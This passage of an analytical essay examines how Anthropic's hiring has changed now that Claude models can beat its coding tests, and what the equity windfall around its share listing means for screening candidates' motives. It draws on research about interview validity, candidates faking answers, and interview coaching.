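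For the next version, Hume tried a problem from his own work, which involved rearranging a table of data in a chip's memory without memory accesses holding each other up. Claude found a solution he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to rule that solution out, but Claude solved it once he let it think for longer. In hindsight, Hume thought it was the wrong problem, because engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and Claude had plenty of their work to learn from.

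Hume's third version is much stranger. It consists of puzzles in the style of the games company Zachtronics, whose programming games use tiny, awkward sets of instructions. In one of them, each chip holds only about ten instructions. Candidates must solve Hume's puzzles with as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and he had colleagues confirm that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model. He left out debugging tools on purpose. Candidates can build their own or ask a coding model to make one, and he wants to see how sensibly they decide.

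Hume reports that early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate so far. These results are encouraging, but the original test was most valuable for assessing people with little past work to show. If the new test mostly confirms what is on a résumé, Anthropic gains much less from it.

### Why Anthropic released the original

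Anthropic published the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. It still needed strong engineers, and the best of them could still beat Claude if they had long enough. The released version uses the single-core chip from version 2, so results are comparable with these figures from the post:

| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours, with extra computing power | 2,164 |
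| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours, with extra computing power | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours, with extra computing power | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, with extra computing power | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, with an improved set-up | 1,363 |

Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 came out, to send in their code and a résumé. Hume writes that the fastest human solution is substantially better than anything Claude has achieved, but he doesn't say how many cycles it takes.

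These figures stop at Opus 4.5. Anthropic has released stronger models since, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so people may no longer be ahead. Hume was curious how long the third version of the test would last, and it may no longer work.

### The options and their costs

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He disliked the idea, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because he wanted candidates to stand out under the conditions they would have at work. In an October 2026 survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, around 70 percent of employers had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Anthropic holds all its interviews by video, so testing people in person would be a big change.

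Others suggested allowing AI and passing only those who do substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and by then Claude may have solved most of it. Hume feared that candidates would always be behind Claude and that their best strategy would be to watch it work. A longer test would give them time to catch up, but it would favour applicants with more free time, such as those without children.

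Unfamiliar puzzles avoid this problem but resemble the job less. Hume regrets this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The trade-off is hard to avoid because realistic tasks are usually ones that many engineers have already done and written about, and Claude has learned from their writing. Hume says performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. A candidate who excels at ten-instruction puzzles may or may not be good at spotting subtle errors in a long program by Claude.

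Employers can also watch candidates work live with AI. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, prefers this because she learns more about their coding skills. *A proposal*, by the blogger Seldo (2026), reports that the design firm Canva made an AI-assisted round mandatory in 2025 and that Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding rounds with an AI-assisted one. But watching candidates takes staff time, and Anthropic created its take-home test because it had too many candidates to interview. Hume also thinks a normal 50-minute interview is too short for a candidate to understand an unfamiliar system and build tools for it.

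Asking a question in a live interview doesn't make it harder for AI to solve. In 2023 Hume designed a live interview question to require problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no harder for AI.

Some companies rely on trial periods instead. Seldo reports that Shopify expanded its internship programme from about 100 places a year to more than 1,000. Months of real work are better evidence than any interview, but they are slow and expensive, and Anthropic says on its careers page that it doesn't currently offer internships. For a job with hundreds of applicants, the best compromise may be to narrow the field with a strange puzzle, then have the remaining few use Claude on realistic work in a live session.

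### The manager who stopped giving coding interviews

Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic who has worked on the Claude Code desktop app, dropped the coding interview in October 2026. He had considered it a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams. In *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026), he sees no more point now in a small web-programming exercise than in a quiz on assembly, low-level code that few programmers still write by hand. Claude is better at both, and he says his "most impactful builders" succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

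Hume could no longer tell a candidate's work from Claude's, a problem that a supervised test would fix. Rieseberg, however, thinks the skill itself no longer matters much, so he would learn little even from an honest score by a candidate working alone. If he is right, the employers who are moving their tests into supervised rooms are still measuring the wrong skill.

His evidence is limited, though, because the engineers he has watched presumably had to pass coding interviews to join, so he has seen little of how people who would have failed them do the job. Similarly, height matters in basketball even though it doesn't predict much among professional players. Someone who can't read code may be unable to tell when Claude's code is bad.

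Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking, according to TechSpot. A prototype shows what someone chose to build, a choice they can't leave entirely to Claude. Seldo objects that nobody who hires for "hunger" or "taste" can say what the words mean, and that employers without a test tend to fall back on free-flowing conversation. Seldo cites a 2022 analysis that found a correlation with job performance of 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, in which every candidate gets the same questions.

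The change is one manager's decision, though many reports presented it as company policy. Rieseberg limits it to his own team in the summary of his post, and TechSpot says applicants elsewhere at Anthropic will probably still face a coding round. Almost four weeks after the post, Anthropic's careers page still described live coding for technical roles and advised candidates to be comfortable with basic syntax and standard libraries. Companies can be slow to update such pages, but nothing suggests that other teams have made the same change.

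Rieseberg doubts that the coding interview will come back. Other teams may drop it too, since any team whose engineers mostly direct Claude has the same reason to.

### Judgment and values in place of test scores

When a skill test separates candidates less well, the other parts of the process have more influence on who is hired, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 100 engineers apply for ten jobs. If 15 pass the coding test, the later stages eliminate only five people. If 60 pass, the later stages eliminate 50, and most of the selection depends on impressions of judgment, references and the culture interview. Something like this is probably happening at Anthropic, but that is an inference, because the company has not said that values now count for more when it hires engineers.

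Anthropic's own research supports part of this idea. For a report on employment at the company, Wilmers and colleagues used automated coding to classify interviewers' comments on scorecards for thousands of employees since 2024. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, interviewers for technical roles shifted their emphasis from specialist knowledge to autonomy and judgment. For non-technical roles, they put more emphasis on customer awareness and orientation towards the mission, and wrote less about the ability to carry out tasks. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to 15 percent for technical roles and from about 7 to 28 percent for non-technical roles.

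The direct evidence of a growing emphasis on the mission covers only non-technical jobs, where the decline of coding tests can't be the cause. Claude may have made written exercises for those jobs less informative too, or managers may have started to care more about the mission as the company grew. Interviewers can also write more about a quality without giving it more weight in the decision.

The evidence on judgment is stronger, but it is unclear how Anthropic tests for it. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, by the software engineer Hochstein (2026), quotes someone from the company report who said that AI "basically overnight changed what we were looking for" in performance engineers. Hochstein finds no evidence in the report that the company has redesigned its interviews, and suspects that it has no separate interview for judgment or autonomy but tries to observe them during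 coding and system design rounds. If so, a team that drops the coding round also loses one of its chances to see how a candidate makes decisions.

A candidate can have good judgment without being aligned with the mission. Motives probably matter more as directing AI agents becomes more common, because an engineer who directs a dozen of them makes many decisions that no colleague sees.

The change is hardest on people at the start of their careers. Junior staff made up 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent in 2026. The main reason seems to be that Claude now does much of the routine work they used to do. Seldo thinks employers across the industry also avoid juniors because they can't tell which will be good. Hume's original test helped with this by letting a student with an empty résumé prove their ability in four hours. Without such a test, the same student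 has to compete on past achievements and stories about difficult decisions at work, and has few of either.

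## Pay, equity and the question about the stock going to zero

Anthropic is learning less about applicants from skill tests, so it relies more on what they say about their motives. But the company's success has given applicants a large financial reason to say whatever gets them hired. Anthropic's most direct response is to ask a question about money in the culture interview.

### The question and its history

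Axios reported on 24 August 2026 that an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remember a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Interviewers work from suggestions, so both versions are probably in use. The question about the stock is much harder, because an employee could lose most of what they own if the stock became worthless, but might not notice the financial effect of a month's delay to a product.

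On Blind, a site where workers post anonymously about employers, one candidate recalled answering, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and adding that they wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a lasting business. The interviewer didn't seem to like this, perhaps expecting more indifference to money. But the question supposes that safety and the business have come into conflict, and the candidate also avoided choosing between them by saying they would like both.

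It is unclear when Anthropic began to ask this. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) presented it as something the company was "now" asking as the stock market listing approached. Two former employees told Axios that it had not been part of the process before, but posts on Blind indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. These accounts are compatible if the former employees left before then, or if only some interviewers used the question at first. If the posts are right, Anthropic was asking it months before it publicly filed for the listing, so the listing can't have been the only reason for it. Staff already held valuable shares by then, though. According to Axios, Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees join for the right reasons, and the question addresses that worry directly.

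### How much money is at stake

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026. At that price its staff held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*. The company's filings support a similar total. They show that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards, as reported by Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price, the options were worth about $80 each, or $144 billion in total, and the other awards were worth $91 billion if each is worth a full share.

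The average overstates what a typical employee has, because the earliest staff own so much. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. That is about half the staff, so the typical stake is probably near $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

Hill also estimated that 598 employees other than the founders have at least $100 million. Reuters cited Hill's report, and Fore (2026) brought the number to a wider audience in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*. CNBC's count was "at least 400". Hill's estimates come from a model, so it is safer to say that several hundred employees have that much.

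All these figures rise and fall with the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and fell to $88.91 on its second. The average holder lost about $4.5 million on paper that day. By 30 November the price was around $105.

People who apply now can't expect the same windfall, because early staff could buy shares for a few dollars, while a new recruit's equity normally starts at about the market price. The pay is still very good, though. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, plus equity, for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

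### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. A candidate who would be miserable at a company that might give up its profits has a reason to say so and work elsewhere. But if that candidate expects to make $10 million there, they may decide to take the job anyway.

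A costly signal, such as an application essay that took an evening to write before chatbots, works only if it requires the right amount of sacrifice. Suppose getting the job is worth V to a candidate. The signal separates committed people from the rest if the sacrifice is less than V for committed people and more than V for everyone else. If it is less than V for everybody, everybody sends the signal and the employer learns nothing from it.

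A screen can therefore stop working even if the employer never changes it. For example, a year of low-paid work at a safety charity might once have deterred somebody who only wanted an ordinary engineering salary, but it is well worth it for somebody who expects to earn millions afterwards.

Candidates can tell an interviewer that they could accept the stock becoming worthless, whatever their motives, because saying so risks nothing. The answer on Blind was riskier, because a candidate who admits to caring about money risks losing the job. People who are willing to lie have no reason to take that risk, so the admission is some evidence of honesty. It is also evidence that the candidate cares about money, but nearly everyone does. An interviewer who marks such an answer down penalises candour and teaches the next candidate to hide the same feeling.

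How interviewers score the question therefore determines what it tests. If they want a calm "yes", they are mostly testing preparation, especially since two news outlets have published the question and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Interviewers can test candour and learn a little about motive if they give credit for mixed feelings and ask what the candidate has given up in the past.

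The question also misses motives other than money. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), the engineer Ivan Vendrov recalls that he was hesitating between Anthropic and a short contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's founders took him aside. The founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. In retrospect, Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join. Someone drawn to a company by its access to power, or by the feeling of being among people who matter, could readily tell an interviewer that they would accept the stock going to zero.

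The best argument for the question is that it works as a warning. A recruit who has considered before signing that the stock could become worthless has less reason to feel cheated if the company later gives up revenue for safety, and some candidates may realise they don't want the risk. The warning can work even if everyone knows the question in advance and nobody's answer is reliable.

### What an honest candidate could say

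A decent person can hate losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused it. The version of the question Axios reported is about how candidates would *feel*, which is easy to confuse with what they would *do*. An honest candidate could separate the two by saying that they would be upset, for themselves and for colleagues with mortgages, and would want to see the evidence. The candidate could add that if the evidence was good, they would help to shut the work down properly, and that they hope they wouldn't look for reasons to doubt the evidence because of their shares.

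A candidate could also say that nobody knows how they would behave with $10 million at stake, which is true and more useful to the interviewer than a promise. The interviewer could then ask what the candidate would do now to make the right choice easier later, such as selling shares regularly or avoiding a mortgage they could afford only if the share price were high. A person can start carrying out these plans, so they are slightly better than talk alone.

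Some candidates would object to the decision to stop because they think it would harm the mission. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers might take its place, a worry that also divided people over version 3 of its scaling policy. A candidate who says this may be rationalising a wish to keep the money, or may have thought harder about the problem than the interviewer has. The interviewer could ask whether the candidate would still object if they owned no shares, but that answer would also be easy to fake.

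Candidates could reasonably ask the company the same question. Anthropic refused a deal that would have given the US military unfettered use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. Axios says it is unclear whether this cost the company money overall, since the Claude app topped the US app charts after the dispute. Fore reported that Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Mowshowitz concludes from the share-sale filing that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety when it addresses investors.

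The difference in tone is understandable, because no company wants to tell prospective investors that it might make their shares worthless. But investors could lose their money in the same scenario Anthropic describes to candidates, so they have at least as much reason to want a clear account of when it might happen.

### The equity pledge

Between October 2022 and May 2023, the period his recollections cover, an Anthropic recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and said that all the founders had done so. He recalls the request as a bit ambiguous, and a candidate could easily wonder whether the job offer depended on the answer. Vendrov wrote from memory more than three years later and gives the gist of conversations, so the exact wording is uncertain.

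A pledge like this can separate candidates in a way that an interview answer can't. Suppose a candidate expects equity worth $3 million from Anthropic and $2 million from a rival, but would have to give away two-thirds of the Anthropic equity, keeping only $1 million. Someone who cares only about money would take the rival's offer, while someone who cares enough about the mission or the charities would still join Anthropic.

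But if the Anthropic equity is worth $9 million, the candidate keeps $3 million after the donation, and even someone who cares only about money would sign the pledge. The pledge was therefore a better test in 2022, when the shares might have ended up worthless, than it would be now. A pledge that people can withdraw is an even weaker test, because they can sign it to get the job and change their minds later.

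The company learns something from who walks away if the pledge is compulsory, or from who agrees if it is truly optional and has no effect on the offer. If candidates can't tell which it is, some will agree because they are afraid to refuse, so a yes is hard to interpret. Candidates must also guess whether a question about charity is really a question about the job, which is unpleasant.

A pledge is also better evidence of generosity than of concern about AI safety. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the charities hoping to benefit from the new wealth work on causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. An engineer who joins to pay for malaria treatment may be admirable but have no particular view about the dangers of AI.

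The founders now promise to give away 80 percent of their equity. Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so each would give away about $15.9 billion and keep about $4 billion. But Canelakes notes that the share-sale filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The pledges will be much better evidence of motive once the founders have transferred the shares.

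### The donation match

Anthropic also adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs. According to its careers page, the current match is 1:1 on up to 25 percent of an employee's equity grant. A recruit with a $4 million grant can donate $1 million and have the company add another $1 million. Canelakes found in plan documents filed with the share sale that Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, so a $1 million donation from one of them would bring charities $4 million.

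The match makes giving more attractive only to people who care about the charities. Someone who would hesitate to give $1 million to do $1 million of good may find it easy if the gift does $4 million of good. But the higher rate also attracts people who care less, so a donation matched at 3:1 is slightly weaker evidence of generosity than the same donation matched at 1:1.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, they had pledged about $23 billion in stock and would draw roughly $53 billion in matches. If every pledged share is matched at either the old rate or the new one, about $15 billion of the $23 billion came from longer-serving staff. The pledges equal roughly a twelfth of all staff equity at that price. Giving up that much money is better evidence of their character than anything they said in an interview.

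The pledges are only weak evidence about the interview, because employees make them after being hired and the old matching rate was more generous. A company with no culture interview might see a similar result if it offered a three-to-one match to people who had suddenly become rich. The careers page lists the match as a benefit, without stating that the company expects staff to pledge.

The match also complicates the question about the stock. A longer-serving employee who owns 1,000 shares and pledges 500 keeps 500, while charities get 2,000, counting the match. If the stock goes to zero, the charities lose four times as much as the employee does. A selfless person may then be very reluctant to let the price collapse, because they see each share as treatment for sick children.

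The company's own giving creates the same incentive. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Donating equity reduces the greed that might distort a safety decision, but it can also give people a more respectable reason to protect the share price. Interviewers could usefully ask candidates who plan to donate equity how they would feel if a safety decision made the shares they had pledged to charity worthless too.

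Anthropic's other shareholders bear part of the cost of this generosity. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that figures the company showed prospective investors before the listing included a large non-cash expense connected with its giving. Anthropic has therefore encouraged staff to donate partly at its own expense, though it pays in shares rather than cash.

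### Offers without negotiation

Anthropic's rule against negotiating pay has a small screening effect, because a candidate who insists on another 20 percent has to go elsewhere. But accepting a very high first offer is hardly a sacrifice, so the company learns little about the candidates who accept.

The rule probably does more to protect committed candidates. An employer who negotiates pay can offer less to somebody who badly wants the job, and a company that has just spent an hour asking candidates how much they care about its mission would know which ones do. With fixed offers, candidates can be enthusiastic in the culture interview without lowering their pay. The rule also stops the best bargainers from earning more than equally good colleagues, which fits Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers to some of his staff.

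Candidates still have a financial reason to say the right thing. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if "your salary goes up by $200,000". Candidates can't haggle over pay at Anthropic, so they can gain only by getting an offer or by getting one for a more senior job. This gives them more reason to prepare for the interviews, including the one about values.

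### Whether high pay helps or harms the mission

The case against high pay is that it attracts people who want money and gives them a reason to pretend they want something else. It can also change people who arrived with better motives. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed Vendrov at Anthropic three years earlier and that he now finds everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. He worked at Anthropic when a recruiter was asking about equity pledges, so asking did not keep greed out, at least in his experience. This is only one person's account, though, and he doesn't say how many colleagues felt the same way.

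Low pay would have its own selection effects. Anthropic competes with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for researchers and engineers, and most people who care about AI risk also care about their rent, their parents and their children's education. If Anthropic paid half as much as its rivals, it would lose some of these people. Those who still joined would include people with family money, who can afford to act on principle, and people so convinced that Anthropic is right that they would work there for almost nothing. The second group would be very committed but might not be good at telling the company when it is wrong.

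Moderately lower pay might still be a useful filter. A company that paid 20 percent less than its rivals would put off some people who only compare offers, and it wouldn't make life hard for anyone. But Anthropic can't easily do this with equity, because it doesn't control the share price. Even a small grant can make someone rich if the price rises enough.

Wealth could also make staff more independent. An employee with a few million dollars in the bank can refuse to sign off on a launch, or resign over it, without worrying about the next salary. However, shares an employee can't yet sell have the opposite effect, because bad news about safety could reduce their value in the meantime.

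Most of the staff's wealth is still of that kind. Fore's article on the day of the listing reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Pollard writes that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. For an employee with a typical stake of about $10 million, the first 10 percent is roughly $1 million before tax. That is enough to leave a job one objects to, but the other $9 million still depends on the share price.

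Staff will be freer to leave once the restrictions end, and some will. The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised this possibility on the morning trading began. Departures alone will not show people's motives, since a committed researcher might leave to start a safety charity, while others might leave because they are bored. Those who stay will be working when they could easily afford not to, which will show that they want something from Anthropic besides the money they already have. That could be interesting work, good colleagues or more shares as easily as the mission.

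## Whether an interview can detect motivation

Anthropic will learn a good deal about its staff from who stays once they can afford to leave, but it has to choose them beforehand, largely on the basis of conversation. Mission screening of this kind makes sense if four things are true:

1. Applicants differ in their motives.
2. An interview can tell those motives apart.
3. The motives last after the person is hired.
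4. They change what staff do at work.

The first claim is easy to accept. Axios reported that Dario Amodei has doubts about why newer employees join, and these also bear on the second claim. Those employees had presumably all passed the culture interview, so if his doubts are justified, the interview has let in some people with the wrong motives.

### What interviews predict

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the average validity at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, the figures that the blogger Seldo cites. Structured interviews, which use a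 fixed scoring scale, ranked highest of all the methods compared, ahead of work samples and intelligence tests.

These numbers mean that an employer who picks two candidates at random and hires the one with the higher interview score would get the better worker about 64 percent of the time with a structured interview and 56 percent with an unstructured one, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would pick the better worker 50 percent of the time.

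Sackett and colleagues combined two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. This gave them 105 results for structured interviews, covering about 7,900 people, and 32 for unstructured ones, covering about 3,100, with a little overlap. The raw correlations averaged 0.32 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones. But supervisors' ratings are a rough measure of performance, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so the researchers divided the correlations by about 0.77, the square root of the ratings' assumed reliability of 0.60. This correction accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.32 to 0.42.

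The best-known earlier estimates, from 1998, were 0.51 and 0.38. They included a further correction because employers see only the later work of people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers had applied this correction to many studies that didn't need it. Some specialists disagree and think the new figures are too low, but structured interviews do better in both sets.

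Validity also varies a lot around these averages. About nine in ten structured interviews should have a validity above 0.18. The equivalent figure for unstructured interviews is −0.01, so an employer using one can't be confident that it works at all.

Anthropic's culture interview seems to fall between the two types, since interviewers get suggested questions but no full script. Millet, whose firm sells hiring tests, argues that a company whose interviewers each ask a values question differently and score it by instinct has "stopped measuring the candidate and started measuring the interviewer". He recommends asking everyone the same questions in the same order and writing down beforehand what good and poor answers contain. Anthropic could do most of this by using the same opening question and scoring scale for everyone, while still letting interviewers choose their follow-up questions.

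More scorers would help too. According to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by the coaching company Interviewing.io, interviewers decide by consensus, and the hiring manager has the final say if they can't agree. This conflicts with Huxiu's report that the culture interviewer has a veto. Even if the guide is right, only one person in that discussion has heard the candidate's answers about values at length.

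### Performance and motive

These validity figures measure how well interviews predict job performance, usually as judged by a supervisor, and not how well they detect motives. A supervisor who can see that an engineer's code works still can't see whether the engineer would support a safety decision that made their shares worthless.

*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on this research, distinguishes a method, such as an interview, from the quality it measures. Employers can use a structured interview to assess planning, tact or conscience, and it may work well for one and badly for another. The outcome an employer wants to predict matters as much as the quality being measured. Sackett and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which intelligence was strongly related to how well people carried out their tasks but almost unrelated to misconduct at work.

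Of the selection methods studied, the closest to a measure of motive is the fit between a person's interests and the job. Its average validity is 0.24, based on 80 studies of about 14,500 people, but this varies so much between settings that it would be below −0.08 in about one in ten. Interest fit also differs from mission alignment, since a security engineer's interests could fit the job perfectly even if they would be just as happy protecting a bank.

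Integrity tests, questionnaires about honesty and reliability, have an average correlation of 0.31 with job performance. But that figure combines two meta-analyses of about 7,000 people each, which found correlations of 0.44 and 0.18. Sackett and colleagues say nobody knows why the results differ. If researchers can't agree on how well a standard integrity questionnaire works, Anthropic should be modest about what it can learn from one conversation.

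Another reason to expect worse results for motives is that a candidate at Anthropic may have millions of dollars to gain by pretending. In the newer of the two interview meta-analyses, 74 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job and so had little to gain by it.

### How often candidates fake, and whether anyone notices

Most candidates are not fully honest in interviews. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, ran six studies with 1,346 participants. More than 90 percent of undergraduate job candidates admitted to some faking. The researchers defined faking broadly enough to include exaggeration and deliberate omission, but between 28 and 75 percent admitted to kinds closer to lying.

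Some kinds of faking are much more common than others. In one of the studies, 260 final-year students anonymously rated how much they had done each of 64 things in interviews, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent). Inventing experiences, or borrowing other people's, mostly scored below 2. Pretending to share the interviewer's opinions scored about 2.5, and flattering the interviewer or the employer about 3. This is a problem for a culture interview, because someone who would never claim a degree they don't have may be willing to overstate how much they care about a company's mission.

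Faking can also raise scores. In *Tell me sweet little lies*, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) gave participants simulated interviews, asking them to answer honestly in one condition and as an applicant would in the other. Participants scored higher when they answered as applicants, and the gain was larger for those with higher cognitive ability and those who were better at working out what the interviewer was looking for. Anthropic's other tests select for ability, and the company has published plenty about what it looks for, so its candidates are probably better than most at faking if they want to.

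Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Buehl and colleagues describe one in which people asked to imagine they really wanted the job scored no higher than people asked to be honest. In another, which offered $50 to the top scorers, the difference was moderate. A job offer from Anthropic is a far stronger incentive than $50, so these experiments may well understate the problem.

Faking does not make interviews useless, however. Buehl and colleagues found that answers given in the role of applicant predicted academic performance better than honest answers did, probably because working out what an interviewer wants takes intelligence, which also helps with exams. But honest answers better predicted contextual performance, such as helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. Anthropic has other ways to find clever people. It uses the culture interview to find people who will, for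 example, raise an awkward concern that nobody asked them to look for, which is much closer to contextual performance than to academic performance.

Interviewers rarely notice when a candidate is faking. *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* describes five experiments in which 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers often failed to spot candidates' tactics. Buehl and colleagues, reviewing this research, add that hiring experience doesn't seem to help. So having someone from marketing conduct the interview may not make Anthropic much worse at detecting faking.

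In an experiment by Levashina and Campion, answers to questions about past behaviour were harder to fake than answers to questions about imaginary situations. Anthropic's question about a moral quandary the candidate has faced is therefore probably more informative than its question about the stock going to zero.

The same experiment found that follow-up questions increased faking. One of the researchers told Purdue University that a follow-up may reveal what the interviewer is interested in, so candidates exaggerate or conceal accordingly. This raises doubts about Anthropic's interviews, in which interviewers rely on follow-ups to get past rehearsed answers.

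It doesn't settle the matter, though, because people can fake more and still get caught more often. Much probably depends on what the interviewer asks. Nobody can check a candidate's answer to "How did you feel about that?", but a former colleague could confirm the answer to "Who disagreed with you, and what did they do next?" According to Interviewing.io's guide, Anthropic asks referees how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work. Comparing their answers with the candidate's own would probably catch more invented stories than watching the candidate's face. Warning candidates not to fake might also help, since a warning reduced faking in one simulated interview that Buehl and colleagues cite.

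### The market for coaching

Candidates can pay for private coaching to get better at the interview. A presenter on Bloomberg television said that applicants were spending $4,600 "on average", and The Decoder also gives this widely repeated figure as an average, for "some applicants". Neither says how many people paid or who calculated the figure. It presumably leaves out everyone who paid nothing, and a few very expensive packages could make it much higher than what a typical customer spends.

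Candidates have a financial reason to pay for coaching. With the $200,000 rise in salary that Aline Lerner mentions, $4,600 of coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it increases the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points, ignoring tax and the value of the shares. Some coaches provide material on the questions to expect, and others offer mock interviews. Interviewing.io sells sessions with an Anthropic engineer.

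The firm's guide also describes an unrehearsed answer as messier and more personal than a rehearsed one, with some real uncertainty and perhaps a wrong start that the candidate corrects. It advises candidates to be "skeptical, not a fanboy". It also tells them not to script their answers, and its advice to read Amodei's essays and form their own view is what a sincere candidate should do anyway. But candidates can also learn from the guide to hesitate on purpose, which makes hesitation a less reliable sign of sincerity for interviewers.

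The little research there is on coaching is more encouraging than this suggests. In a 1998 study of police and fire department staff competing for promotion, Todd Maurer and colleagues found that those who attended a coaching session tended to score higher in structured interviews. Attendance was voluntary, so part of the difference may be because keener candidates chose to attend. In a 2008 study, Maurer and colleagues found that coaching, if anything, made interview scores more valid, perhaps because it helped competent people give organised answers.

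Those interviews tested whether people knew how to do a job. Coaching a good firefighter to explain how to handle a fire makes the firefighter's skill easier to see. When an interview tests motive, coaching can also make committed people easier to recognise, but it can teach uncommitted people to sound committed too.

### How the result depends on who applies

Even if an interview detects motives fairly well, most of the people who pass it can still be insincere. This depends on the share of applicants who are sincere (the base rate) and the share of insincere applicants who pass (the false pass rate).

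In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people take an interview that passes 80 percent of sincere applicants and 30 percent of insincere ones.

| Applicants | Sincere people who pass | Insincere people who pass | Sincere share of those who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% sincere | 480 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 80% |
| 20% sincere | 160 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 40% |
| 20% sincere, and coaching raises the false pass rate to 50% | 160 of 200 | 400 of 800 | about 29% |

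The interview's questions, interviewers and standards are the same in the first two rows, but in the second row most of the people who pass are insincere, because far more insincere people took the interview. Coaching then raises the proportion of insincere people among those who pass.

The example makes fairly favorable assumptions about the interview's accuracy. In the first row, the correlation between being sincere and passing is 0.5. That is higher than the average validity of structured interviews for predicting job performance, which is probably easier to judge than sincerity.

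If only 20 percent of applicants are sincere, the company would have to cut the false pass rate to 5 percent to get back to a group that is 80 percent sincere. No interview research suggests that this is realistic. A second interview with the original pass rates would raise the sincere share to 64 percent, since 128 of the 160 sincere people and 72 of the 240 insincere ones who passed the first would also pass the second. But the company would have rejected 72 of the 200 sincere applicants. The calculation also assumes that the two interviews make independent mistakes, but somebody who has paid for coaching will probably be convincing in both.

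A company in this position may find it easier to change who applies than to improve the interview. For instance, it could approach people who worked on AI safety before the work paid well. It should also track its overall pass rate, because a rise could be a sign of coaching. In the example, coaching raises the rate from 40 to 56 percent, although a better group of applicants would raise it too.

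Anthropic's actual base rate and false pass rate are unknown, probably even to Anthropic. To estimate them, it would need to know which employees were sincere when they applied, and it never sees how the people it rejected would have behaved.

### Whether motives last and affect conduct

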